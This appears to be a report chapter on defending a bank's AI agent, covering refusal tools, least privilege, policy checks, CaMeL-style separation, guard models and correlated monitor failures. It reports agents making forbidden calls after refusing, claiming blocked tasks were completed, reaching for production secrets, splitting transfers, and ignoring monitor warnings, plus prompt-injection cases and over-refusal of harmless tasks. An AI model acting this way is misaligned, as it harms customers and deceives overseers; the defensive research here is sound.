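The NCSC's account doesn't establish that attackers choose open models because those models refuse fewer requests, and price may matter more to them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the most prominent of the automated tools is Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. Developers originally made such tools for authorised security testing. According to the NCSC, the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, but the tools work faster and more persistently than people, and at low cost.

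Training one company's model to refuse every request to break into a hospital won't protect the hospital from someone using a different model. The hospital's own defences still work whichever model the attacker picks. The NCSC believes standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and the current tools are fairly easy to detect because they generate so much activity.

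## Limits on action that do not rely on the model's judgement

A bank can also protect itself from its own agent with limits that hold whatever the model decides. Tool calls cause harm only when the model attempts something harmful and the attempt takes effect, and these limits mainly make the attempt less likely to take effect. Most of them apply after the model produces its output and before the harness executes it. A few simpler rules for the harness preserve the refusals that a model already makes.

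### Making a refusal final

Some harnesses treat a refusal as a missing tool call and keep running the model until it makes one. A developer can instead give the model a tool for declining, with a field for the reason, and have the harness end the task when the model calls it.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents act more safely when they can quit a task at any point. The harness can make quitting final, but the model still has to choose it. The study gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with a well-meaning user and an ambiguous instruction, such as granting delivery access to "Alice Smith" without enough detail to identify the right person. Just offering the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the agent that it *must* quit if it couldn't rule out harm, or needed more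 information, raised the score by 0.40. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly.

Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, although GPT-4o's fell by 0.31. Helpfulness could fall further in ordinary use, because the researchers chose risky, ambiguous tasks on which most of the agents were already doing badly. They didn't include malicious users, so the results don't show that the option would help against them.

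Two other rules are inferences from earlier experiments, and I know of no direct test of either:

- The harness should stop when it can't read the model's reply. The harness in the Milgram-style experiment asked again, and may have discarded many refusals that way.
- The harness should not automatically retry after a refusal. In PropensityBench, GPT-4o often gave up on a task and then used the forbidden tool under later pressure.

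Both rules would also stop some legitimate tasks, so a bank would need staff who can review a stopped request and restart it. The stop should apply to the account or the requested transfer as well as the conversation. Otherwise, a thief could hang up and call again.

Some direct evidence supports keeping the model's earlier objections in its context. In the Milgram-style experiment, fewer trials reached the last shock when the harness kept the model's comments. The experiment did not use a working agent, so applying the result to a bank is still an inference.

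### Limiting what the agent can reach

None of these rules help if the model never refuses, but the bank can still limit whose instructions the agent acts on and what it can access.

The harness should establish the caller's identity through a login or another check outside the conversation. For a customer service agent, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking for the customer's credentials before the agent acts, or restricting the whole session to that customer's data. A caller then gains no permissions by claiming to be the branch manager. Such a check would have stopped the impersonation of Ash's owner, and probably the password resets by Meta's support agent.

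*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The bank could let the agent see one customer's accounts and pay that customer's registered payees, instead of giving it credentials for the whole payment system. Least privilege would also have limited how many private emails Ash could disclose.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment with only the connections that the work requires. It is useful for agents that write and run code, such as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an agent that analyses company databases in Python. A sandbox keeps faulty or malicious code away from other systems without making the agent less useful, but the code can still reveal data in the results it returns. A sandbox offers little protection in the wire transfer example, because a real payment has to reach the payment system outside it.

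### Checking each tool call

A *policy check* is ordinary code that allows or blocks a tool call by fixed rules. In *AgentSpec*, a language for writing such rules, each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule could apply to every transfer, check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses include stopping the agent, running a fixed action or asking the model to reconsider, although the last relies on the model again.

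Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Reviewers let 58 of the flagged programs run because the code looked harmless.

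In tests with simulated household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they tested, so the results mostly show that rules can stop dangers someone has foreseen. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 71% of the robot hazards. One rule for the coding agent missed sensitive files that weren't in its examples, and one for the robots banned pouring any liquid, even to water a plant.

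Fixed rules are also hard to write for an agent with many different tasks, because rules loose enough for every task may be too loose for any particular one. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address this by creating a policy for each request:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which calls the task needs. It does this before the agent reads any outside material.
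2. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that they don't explicitly allow.
3. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose changes to the rules. A *solver*, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones didn't.

If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

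$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval. A prompt injection might cause the model to propose a looser policy, but it can't make the solver classify that policy as tighter.

Shi and colleagues found that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents lost little usefulness on either. In these runs, every loosening of the policy was approved automatically, so the results don't depend on the solver. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the protection came from writing the rules before the agent read anything hostile. Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which was already fairly resistant, cutting its attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

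*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and because malicious tool results could loosen those rules. The solver prevents this loosening only if someone rejects the bad changes. Progent also assumes that the user is honest, so a thief's request to send money abroad could produce a policy that allows the transfer.

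### Separating the plan from the data

A prompt injection can work because the model reads the attacker's text while it can still choose actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What remains possible |
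|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't do tasks that the list doesn't cover |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside data | An injection can change a call's contents, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
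| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | The second model can return a false value |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and the second model | False values can still reach the tool calls |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | The prompt can still influence the action chosen earlier |

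The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, CaMeL combines two models with an *interpreter*, which is ordinary software that runs the plan and calls the tools.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to pay the invoice in an email from a builder. The planning model receives this request but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the transfer. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the two values. The interpreter labels each value with its source and runs a policy check before the transfer.

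If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the attacker the customer's bank statements, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends them. An instruction to replace the account number is harder to stop, since the program needs an account number from the email. The quarantined model may return the attacker's number, but the label shows that the number came from the email, so the policy can block the payment or require confirmation.

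*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows how much CaMeL's security depends on this last check. With CaMeL's policies turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

Separation can also fail when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one test without policy checks, the planning model wrote a program that carried out any instructions in the file, so the attacker's text controlled the actions again. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such requests as a general limit of defences that track where data comes from. A customer who asks an agent to pay whatever account an invoice names creates a similar problem, because whoever wrote the invoice chooses the recipient.

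### The cost in usefulness

In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) cite a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with almost no successful attacks, but used 2.8 times as many tokens. They then tested CaMeL with two newer models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark.

| | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no defence | 26.5% | 62.4% |
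| Qwen3-235B with CaMeL | 0.5% | 42.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, no defence | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 with CaMeL | 0.3% | 25.8% |

Ma and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own defence, so they had an interest in the outcome. In their results, CaMeL's effect on task completion also varied with the task. With Qwen, its completion rate was within about ten percentage points of the undefended agent's on each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, and higher on one. On AgentDyn's three groups, it completed no tasks with either model. A low attack success rate on AgentDyn is therefore weak evidence of security, because an agent that can't do its work may never reach the point where an attack could succeed.

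*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading new information, while all 60 of AgentDyn's do. AgentDyn's tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. An agent can't finish such a task if its defence ignores every outside instruction. The paper tested ten defences and found that almost all were either insecure or blocked too much legitimate work. Progent also became less useful, because it was harder to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

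Even when the plan is predictable, developers need to document the format of every tool's result in advance, because CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that handles a result before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job.

Separation is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and reports that they used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, or 6.57 times as many with an extra check that compares two models' readings of the screen. An attack that altered the pixels still got past this check, which also did not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones.

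Strict separation suits a wire-transfer agent better than a general assistant, because a transfer has few steps and the bank knows them in advance.

### Approval, delay and reversal

When rules aren't enough to determine whether a tool call is legitimate, the harness can ask a person. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, having people review the initial policy and every change that loosened it reduced the attack success rate to zero. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

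Approval can become routine when people have to review too many actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They give no data, but the concern is reasonable. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers a day, one of them fraudulent. A reviewer who sees every transfer should approve 999 of them and may stop looking closely. If the bank requires review only for the 50 transfers that go to new payees, and the fraudulent one is among them, the reviewer is looking for one case in 50. The bank then has to accept the risk of fraud through existing payees.

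A careful reviewer can also miss an attack that the screen doesn't show. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email that carries stolen data in non-printing characters. For a transfer, the harness should therefore display the amount and account number from the tool call, not the model's summary. It also has to request approval from someone with authority over the account, which Ash failed to do before resetting its email.

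A bank could also hold large transfers for several hours and notify the account holder through a phone number or app already on file. This would make some mistakes and thefts reversible. This suggestion is inferred from what makes transfers dangerous, and none of these studies tested it. The hold would delay urgent payments and would not help against a data leak, since nobody can recall information an attacker has already read.

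### What happens when the harness blocks a call

A policy check works even if the model's judgement conflicts with it or the model has no information about it. For the same reason, blocking an action doesn't show that the model has become safer.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested blocking in their GAP experiment by running the same scenarios with no rules, with rules that only recorded violations, and with rules that blocked forbidden calls. The blocking version also masked personal data in tool results. With neutral prompts, each version had about 252 harmful runs per model.

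Blocking had no detectable effect on how often any of the six models attempted a forbidden call. The largest difference was 4.5 percentage points, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 10 to 13 points or more. Leaks of the planted personal data fell in every model, by between 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 points for GLM-4.7.

The first result was almost inevitable, because a run counted as unsafe as soon as the model attempted one forbidden call, and the model got no notice of the blocking until then. The experiment couldn't show whether blocking discourages later attempts, so testing that would require recording what the model does after a denial, or telling it the rules beforehand. Cartagena and Teixeira mention early observations that some models stop after a denial, others try a different tool, and a few report that they completed the blocked task. A bank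 should therefore rely on the payment system rather than the agent to confirm that a payment went through.

The protection against leaks was also incomplete. The published averages imply that blocking reduced GLM-4.7's leak rate from about 67% to 36%. The remaining leaks may have come from calls that the rules allowed, where masking missed some of the data.

A model's reasoning can depend on outside limits. In one run, Claude recognised that the prompt was an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle" whether the user had permission. The harness's rules blocked the calls, but without them the same decision would have exposed the secrets.

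Yu and colleagues argue that safety tests should record attempts as well as effects. They base this on the gap between Llama 3.1 70B's rate of attempted violations with blocking (82%) and its rate of completed violations without blocking (41%).

A simpler explanation may be that the gap comes from combining the two conditions. The paper gives a total of 100 runs for this comparison and describes 50 runs per condition. If Llama attempted violations equally often in both, in 41 of 50 runs each, there would be 82 attempts in total, and only the 41 in the unblocked runs would take effect. The paper doesn't give the separate counts needed to check this.

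Recording blocked attempts can reveal a change in the model's behaviour that a log of completed actions would miss. Suppose a payment system rejects every transfer without a valid ticket. Before a model upgrade, the model attempts a forbidden transfer in response to 3% of fraudulent requests, and afterwards it does so for 30%. A log of completed transfers would show no fraud in either period. If a developer later added a second payment tool and forgot the ticket check, the new model could do ten times as much damage as the old one, and a bank that hadn't recorded the blocked attempts would have had no warning. Records of these attempts would also help the bank identify attackers and find rules that block legitimate customers.

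Checking only the agent's final answer creates a similar problem. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* that defences could filter out an unsafe final response while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remained unsafe.

### One transfer and three kinds of attack

The value of each limit depends on who is attacking. In each of the table's three cases, the agent receives a request to send $40,000 abroad. The first caller is an impostor, the second is an honest customer whose emailed invoice contains hidden instructions, and the third is a bank employee who is authorised to request payments but wants to steal the money.

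| Limit | Impostor | Hidden instructions in an email | Authorised user with bad intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final refusals | Stops further attempts if the model refuses once | Helps only if the model notices the attack | Stops further attempts if the model refuses once |
| Verified identity | Stops a caller without the customer's credentials | No protection, because the customer is genuine | No protection, but records who made the request |
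| Least privilege | Limits the loss to accounts the session can reach | Keeps the agent away from other accounts and tools | Limits the loss to the employee's own permissions |
| Policy check | Stops a transfer without a valid ticket | Stops a changed account number if the ticket names the recipient | Stops only transfers that break a rule |
| Separate plan and data | No protection, because the impostor's request becomes the plan | Stops added actions, and can flag a changed account number | No protection, because the employee's request becomes the plan |
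| Sandbox | Doesn't stop a real payment | Contains malicious code but doesn't stop a real payment | Doesn't stop a real payment |
| Delay and notification | Gives the real customer time to cancel | Gives the customer time to notice the wrong recipient | Helps if the notice goes to someone else |
| Human approval | Helps if staff contact the real customer | Helps if the screen shows the actual account number | Helps if a second person has to approve |

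An identity check is the most direct defence against the impostor, and it works before the model decides anything. If the impostor has stolen the customer's login, the bank has to rely on the other limits. Requiring a ticket that the impostor can't create would still block the payment. CaMeL's separation of the plan from the data wouldn't help, because CaMeL trusts the user's request.

In the hidden-instructions case, the customer's identity and the amount are both correct. Ma and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, and a planted note tells it to send $1,500 to Eve instead. A rule that only caps transfers at $1,500 would allow both payments. The bank also needs to restrict the recipient, for example to the account named in a ticket or to a list of approved payees.

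The dishonest employee is much harder to stop, because they have a genuine login and may ask to pay a registered supplier that they secretly control. The tool call can look exactly like a legitimate payment. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of checking a call's format. Across 768 tests of 16 models, agents used undocumented parameters in only 0.78% of cases, but expressed unsafe intentions in their written reasoning in 66%. Stated intentions aren't the same as harmful effects, but a check that looked only for unexpected parameters would have missed nearly all of the cases with unsafe intentions.

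A fixed rule can require a second person to create the ticket, even though it can't determine why the employee wants the payment. To steal the money, the employee would then need an accomplice or a colleague who approves the payment by mistake.

The employee could also split the $40,000 into smaller payments that don't need a ticket, as an agent in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank did with a forbidden $2,000 transfer. To catch this, a check has to include earlier payments. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the payments to one recipient over the past week and $L$ is the weekly limit, it should allow a new payment $a$ only when

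$$a + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \le L.$$

This rule stops one foreseeable combination, but the employee could use several recipients or wait until the next week. Other tools can also be combined harmfully, for example by looking up a customer's personal details and then using them to reset a password. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their rules check each call separately, and cite a study in which sequences of individually harmless calls led to harm more than 90% of the time. AgentSpec's rules can take earlier actions into account, but someone still has to anticipate which sequences are dangerous.

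Ma and colleagues' own system, MetaPermit, uses a language model to label whether a call fits the user's request, and a fixed policy then allows or blocks the call. This can catch the payment to Eve, because the user asked to pay Bob, but it can't catch the employee's theft in the same way, because the employee asked for that payment.

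## Defences that still rely on a model

A policy check can block a transfer that has no ticket, but it can't assess whether the caller's story makes sense, so developers use language models for that. They try to make the agent's own model attempt fewer forbidden calls, or they add a second model to catch the calls it does attempt. Both approaches help in tests, but a second model may fail on the same inputs as the first.

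### Safety wording in the system prompt

The easiest defence to add is an extra instruction. In part of the GAP experiment, Cartagena and Teixeira added a short paragraph to the system prompt. They instructed the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. All six models attempted fewer forbidden calls in the harmful scenarios.

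| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety wording | Share of unsafe runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 22% |

Claude's safe rate varied by 21 points across three system prompts and GPT-5.2's by 57, so Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's safety comes largely from its training and GPT-5.2's from its prompt. But Claude had much less room to improve. The last column, calculated from their rates, shows that the prompt wording removed a larger share of Claude's unsafe runs than of GPT-5.2's.

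The safety wording didn't make written refusals reliable. In 219 runs, a model given the wording refused in its text and still made a forbidden call. Nearly half of these runs were in the legal scenarios, where talk of privilege and confidentiality often triggers a written refusal. For DeepSeek, such contradictions rose from 4% to 7% of runs.

Gupta and colleagues also tested their system prompt with safety reminders added. Among requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. For Mistral 7B it went from 25% to 23%, a difference of about one request. The chat version had the same reminders, which may have changed which requests the models refused, so the figures with and without reminders don't come from identical sets of requests. Even so, 39% is too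 high for a bank using Qwen3-14B to rely on reminders.

### Restating the request

A system prompt comes at the start of the context, and tool results pile up after it. Takehi and colleagues partly offset this by repeating the original request just before the final answer, which helped every model they tested. Failures fell by an average of 7.6%. If that figure is relative, the drop is about three percentage points, or about half of the 5.7 points that tools had added.

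Their analysis of successful refusals suggests one reason why the reminder didn't help more. The share of refusals that began by describing the image rose from 19% without tools to 52% with them. The models seem to start by reporting what their tools found, and repeating the request doesn't remove those findings from the context.

Restating the request adds little overhead because it needs no extra model, but it only helps if the request reveals the harmful aim. When a thief splits a theft into separate requests to add a payee, raise a limit and pay the rent, no single message contains that aim.

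### Training a model to check before it acts

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method intended to train models to check for safety before they act. The model writes a plan, can then write a separate safety check, and finally calls a tool, answers or refuses. It refuses by calling a special tool that ends the task.

The training needs no labels for what counts as safe. The model attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt $t_i$ earns

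$$R(t_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(t_i, t_j),$$

where $P$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The training then reinforces attempts that score above the average of their group. Suppose that all four attempts at a suspicious transfer avoid sending the money, but only one explains why. A judge that labelled each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate" would give them all the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them. Comparing pairs still ranks them. The full reward also favours correct formatting and penalises long turns.

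Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models this way. They couldn't train GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they gave those models only the new prompt and the refusal tool. The table shows results before and after these changes. The harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the harmless tasks both come from AgentHarm.

| Model | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Successful attacks through tool results |
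|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt and tool only | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0% → 19% | 67% → 27% |
| GPT-5, prompt and tool only | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0% → 24% | 3% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4, trained | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% |

The paper also reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from never refusing harmful tasks to refusing over 90% of them. I suspect this overstates the change. Neither model had a refusal tool at first, so the measure may have missed refusals the models made in words. GPT-5 scored only 0.11 on harmful tasks before the change, against 0.68 on harmless ones, which is hard to explain if it never declined anything. The harm scores are a better guide, and they show a large improvement for GPT-4o and a small one for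 GPT-5. The change also made both models refuse about a fifth or more of harmless tasks.

Training helped Qwen2.5-7B most. Six repeat runs gave it harm scores between 0.03 and 0.15, all below the original 0.18, so we can be fairly confident that training reduced harm, but not by how much. Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training made it more useful but less safe.

The evidence that the separate safety check itself reduces harm is weaker. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the model refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, well outside the range of the repeat runs, but its harm score of 0.12 was within their range. Qwen3-4B almost stopped using the check during training and wrote one on only 0.1% of turns. A model can also fail to act on a check it has written, as Claude's attempt to read production passwords in the GAP experiment showed.

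### Rehearsing with new tools

MOSAIC changes the model's weights. *ToolShield*, which Li and colleagues built alongside their benchmark of divided tasks, MT-AgentRisk, changes only what the model reads. It prepares an agent for a new tool in four steps:

1. The agent reads the tool's documentation, works out how someone could misuse each function, and writes test cases. Some of these combine the new tool with tools it already has.
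2. It runs the test cases in a sandbox.
3. It summarises what happened in each run and turns the summary into a short safety lesson.
4. It adds the lesson to a list, uses it to improve an existing lesson, or discards it if the list already covers the point.

The harness then adds the list to the agent's context whenever the agent works. For a bank's transfer tool, a lesson might be that adding a new payee and then raising the limit can be preparation for theft.

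On MT-AgentRisk, ToolShield lowered attack success by about 30 percentage points on average. The largest drop was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72% to 22%. On the tasks that security experts had divided by hand, attack success against Claude fell from 93% to 18%, although ToolShield's lessons did not come from such examples. ToolShield had little effect on harmless tasks. Claude refused none of the 170 tested and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% without ToolShield.

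Lessons based on sandbox runs helped more than lessons written straight from the documentation, though both helped. Agents can also use lessons written by another model. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with Claude's lessons than with its own, which suggests that a weaker model can follow a warning it wouldn't have thought of. Generating a lesson cost between $0.16 and $1.06, depending on the model.

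Two later teams compared ToolShield with their own defences, so both had an interest in the result. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost the same improvement as Li and colleagues, with the attack success rate falling from 84% to 55% across six open-weight models. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that the rate fell by only 8 to 17 points in three small models. They generated lessons from file-system tasks alone, which put ToolShield at a disadvantage with other tools. But even on file-system tasks, attacks succeeded between 54% and 67% of the time. Smaller models probably write worse lessons and follow them less consistently.

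### Guards that read one message

A *guard model* is a second model that judges the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Many guards are small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They don't have to finish the agent's task, so a caller's deadline shouldn't affect them as it can affect the agent.

Guard models can judge only what they are shown. A guard that reads only the latest message has no reason to block a request to pay the landlord. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four guard models on 2,653 harmful computer tasks, each divided into steps that look like debugging, auditing or maintenance. When the guards saw only the first step, they flagged fewer than 5% of the tasks. When they saw all the steps together, even the best one flagged at most 27%.

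So a wider view helps, but it isn't enough for a guard trained to recognise harmful text. The guards in this test also received only the instructions, not the agent's actions or their results. A guard that monitors execution may do better, but Li and colleagues found little benefit when they ran LlamaFirewall, which checks both prompts and execution, on 100 divided tasks. It reduced attack success by only 3%.

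Guards that step in during a run have had better results on other kinds of failure. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns from a coding agent's past abnormal runs. The guard cut the rate of abnormal behaviour in Claude Code from 69.0% to 26.7%, with a modest loss of legitimate work. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compares a similar guardrail with system prompt instructions over 580 scenarios. The guardrail scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but corrected only a fifth of the failures. Many of those failures were ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a necessary tool call.

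### Monitors that follow the whole conversation

A *trajectory monitor* keeps track of everything since the conversation began. DART, the system that Wang, Zhang and colleagues built, does this by reading the agent's own activations. After each new message or tool result, it measures how far they have moved from their starting point $h_0$ along a direction $u$ associated with harmful behaviour:

$$A_t = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^{\top} u.$$

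Several small steps towards harm can therefore add up to a warning even if none would trigger one alone. But ordinary tool use also moves the activations, and those movements add up too, so the researchers removed from $u$ the directions in which harmless conversations vary most. In tests where only one or two steps of a long task were malicious, this raised the share of attacks that DART caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model, with no false alarms.

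On MT-AgentRisk, where every message advances the attack, DART flagged every harmful conversation. It also flagged an average of 12% of harmless ones, from none for Qwen3-8B to 28% for Mistral Small. When $A_t$ crosses its threshold, DART adds a reminder to the context that identifies the most suspicious message and tells the agent not to continue.

Attack success fell from 84% to 25%. The remaining attacks succeeded because some agents carried on after the reminder, as Qwen3-32B did in 53% of attacks. The measure can also overstate the defence's success, because it counts an attack as stopped if the agent's final reply is a refusal, even if the damage is already done.

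A bank could instead have the harness end the session when DART raises a flag, so that the model could not ignore the warning. This would stop more attacks, as long as the flag came before the harmful step. It would also end every harmless session that triggered a false alarm, whereas a reminder lets the agent continue.

Other monitors use a separate model. In MAGE, a second model keeps notes on the safety-relevant parts of the conversation and judges each action before the harness runs it. Dai and colleagues found that MAGE roughly halved attack success in three small agents, from 48–66% to 20–34%. It wrongly refused 5 of 50 harmless tasks, all involving databases or the command line, and needed more than eight gigabytes of extra graphics memory.

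Their own system, ReDiR, compresses the conversation into a few vectors and feeds these to the agent's model before each action. It brought attack success on MT-AgentRisk below 8% for all three agents and refused none of the 50 harmless tasks. These results are encouraging, but with only 50 harmless tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6%. ReDiR had also learned from 55 tasks in the same benchmark. On AgentDojo's prompt-injection tests, it reduced attack success against one agent from 20.7% to only 13.1%. MAGE reduced it to 1.2%, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 84% to 69%.

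DART and ReDiR both need access to the model's activations. A bank that rents a closed model can't install either one itself.

### When the agent and the guard fail together

Suppose a bank's agent attempts a forbidden transfer on 20% of fraudulent requests, and a guard misses 10% of fraudulent requests. If the two fail independently, 2% of fraudulent requests ($0.20 \times 0.10$) get past both. If the guard misses only requests on which the agent also fails, 10% get past both, and the guard catches only half of the agent's failures.

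Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures on the same inputs, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

For the bank, this comes to $0.02 + 0.12\rho$. With a correlation of 0.43, about 7% of fraudulent requests would get through, more than three times the 2% the bank would expect from multiplying the two rates.

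When two models judge the same action, a realistic correlation between their misses is 0.43. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found this median correlation between pairs of four language models that judged 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Yang also gave the same actions to a set of 174 fixed rules that search for patterns in the text, and the median correlation between the rules' misses and a model's was 0.01.

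The table compares the number of dangerous actions that both members of a pair missed with the number expected if their misses were independent, calculated from each member's miss rate. Passing an action to a human reviewer counts as a miss.

| Pair | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 8 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 | 6 | 27 |
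| Rules and Claude Haiku | 11 | 14 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 8 | 7 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 |

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 shared about four times as many misses as they would if their misses were independent, and so did the two Claude models. With a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, Yang still found no clear reason to prefer a mix of companies.

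Fixed rules failed on different actions from the models, so adding rules to a guard helps more than adding a second guard. The rules still have to be good, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they weren't written for. The test didn't include attacks adapted to the rules or the models, and an attacker who knew both could look for actions that pass both.

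Yang's models all judged actions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent and its guard fail together. The two can see different information. A guard that sees only the proposed transfer won't read the caller's pleading, but it also won't read anything that exposes the caller's story as false. The bank can measure how often both fail by collecting the forbidden tool calls its agent makes and counting how many the guard misses. Multiplying the fraction missed by the agent's failure rate gives the joint failure rate, even if the failures are correlated.

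Part of the overlap exists because some cases are hard for any model. Yang estimated that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the measure of difficulty. Shared ancestry may account for more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training twice to each of 75 small base models, which came from three training runs on each of 25 datasets. They then measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts got past each model.

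Two copies of the same base model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate training runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. If a developer makes a guard by retraining the agent's base model, the guard may therefore share many of the agent's vulnerabilities.

Using a different base model for the guard reduces the overlap in which attacks succeed, but leaves most of it. The most effective 10% of prompts against one model worked 92% as often against a model with different training data. These were chat models with a billion parameters and the same safety training, so models from different companies may have less in common. However, the best attack template against one model was still the best against a model from a new training run only 27% of the time. An attacker who has beaten the agent would often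 have to adjust the attack to beat the guard as well.

That adjustment may take little effort. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on an older chat model, a guard cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. The guard's 10% miss rate in the bank example also applies to one kind of attacker, and a new kind could raise it.

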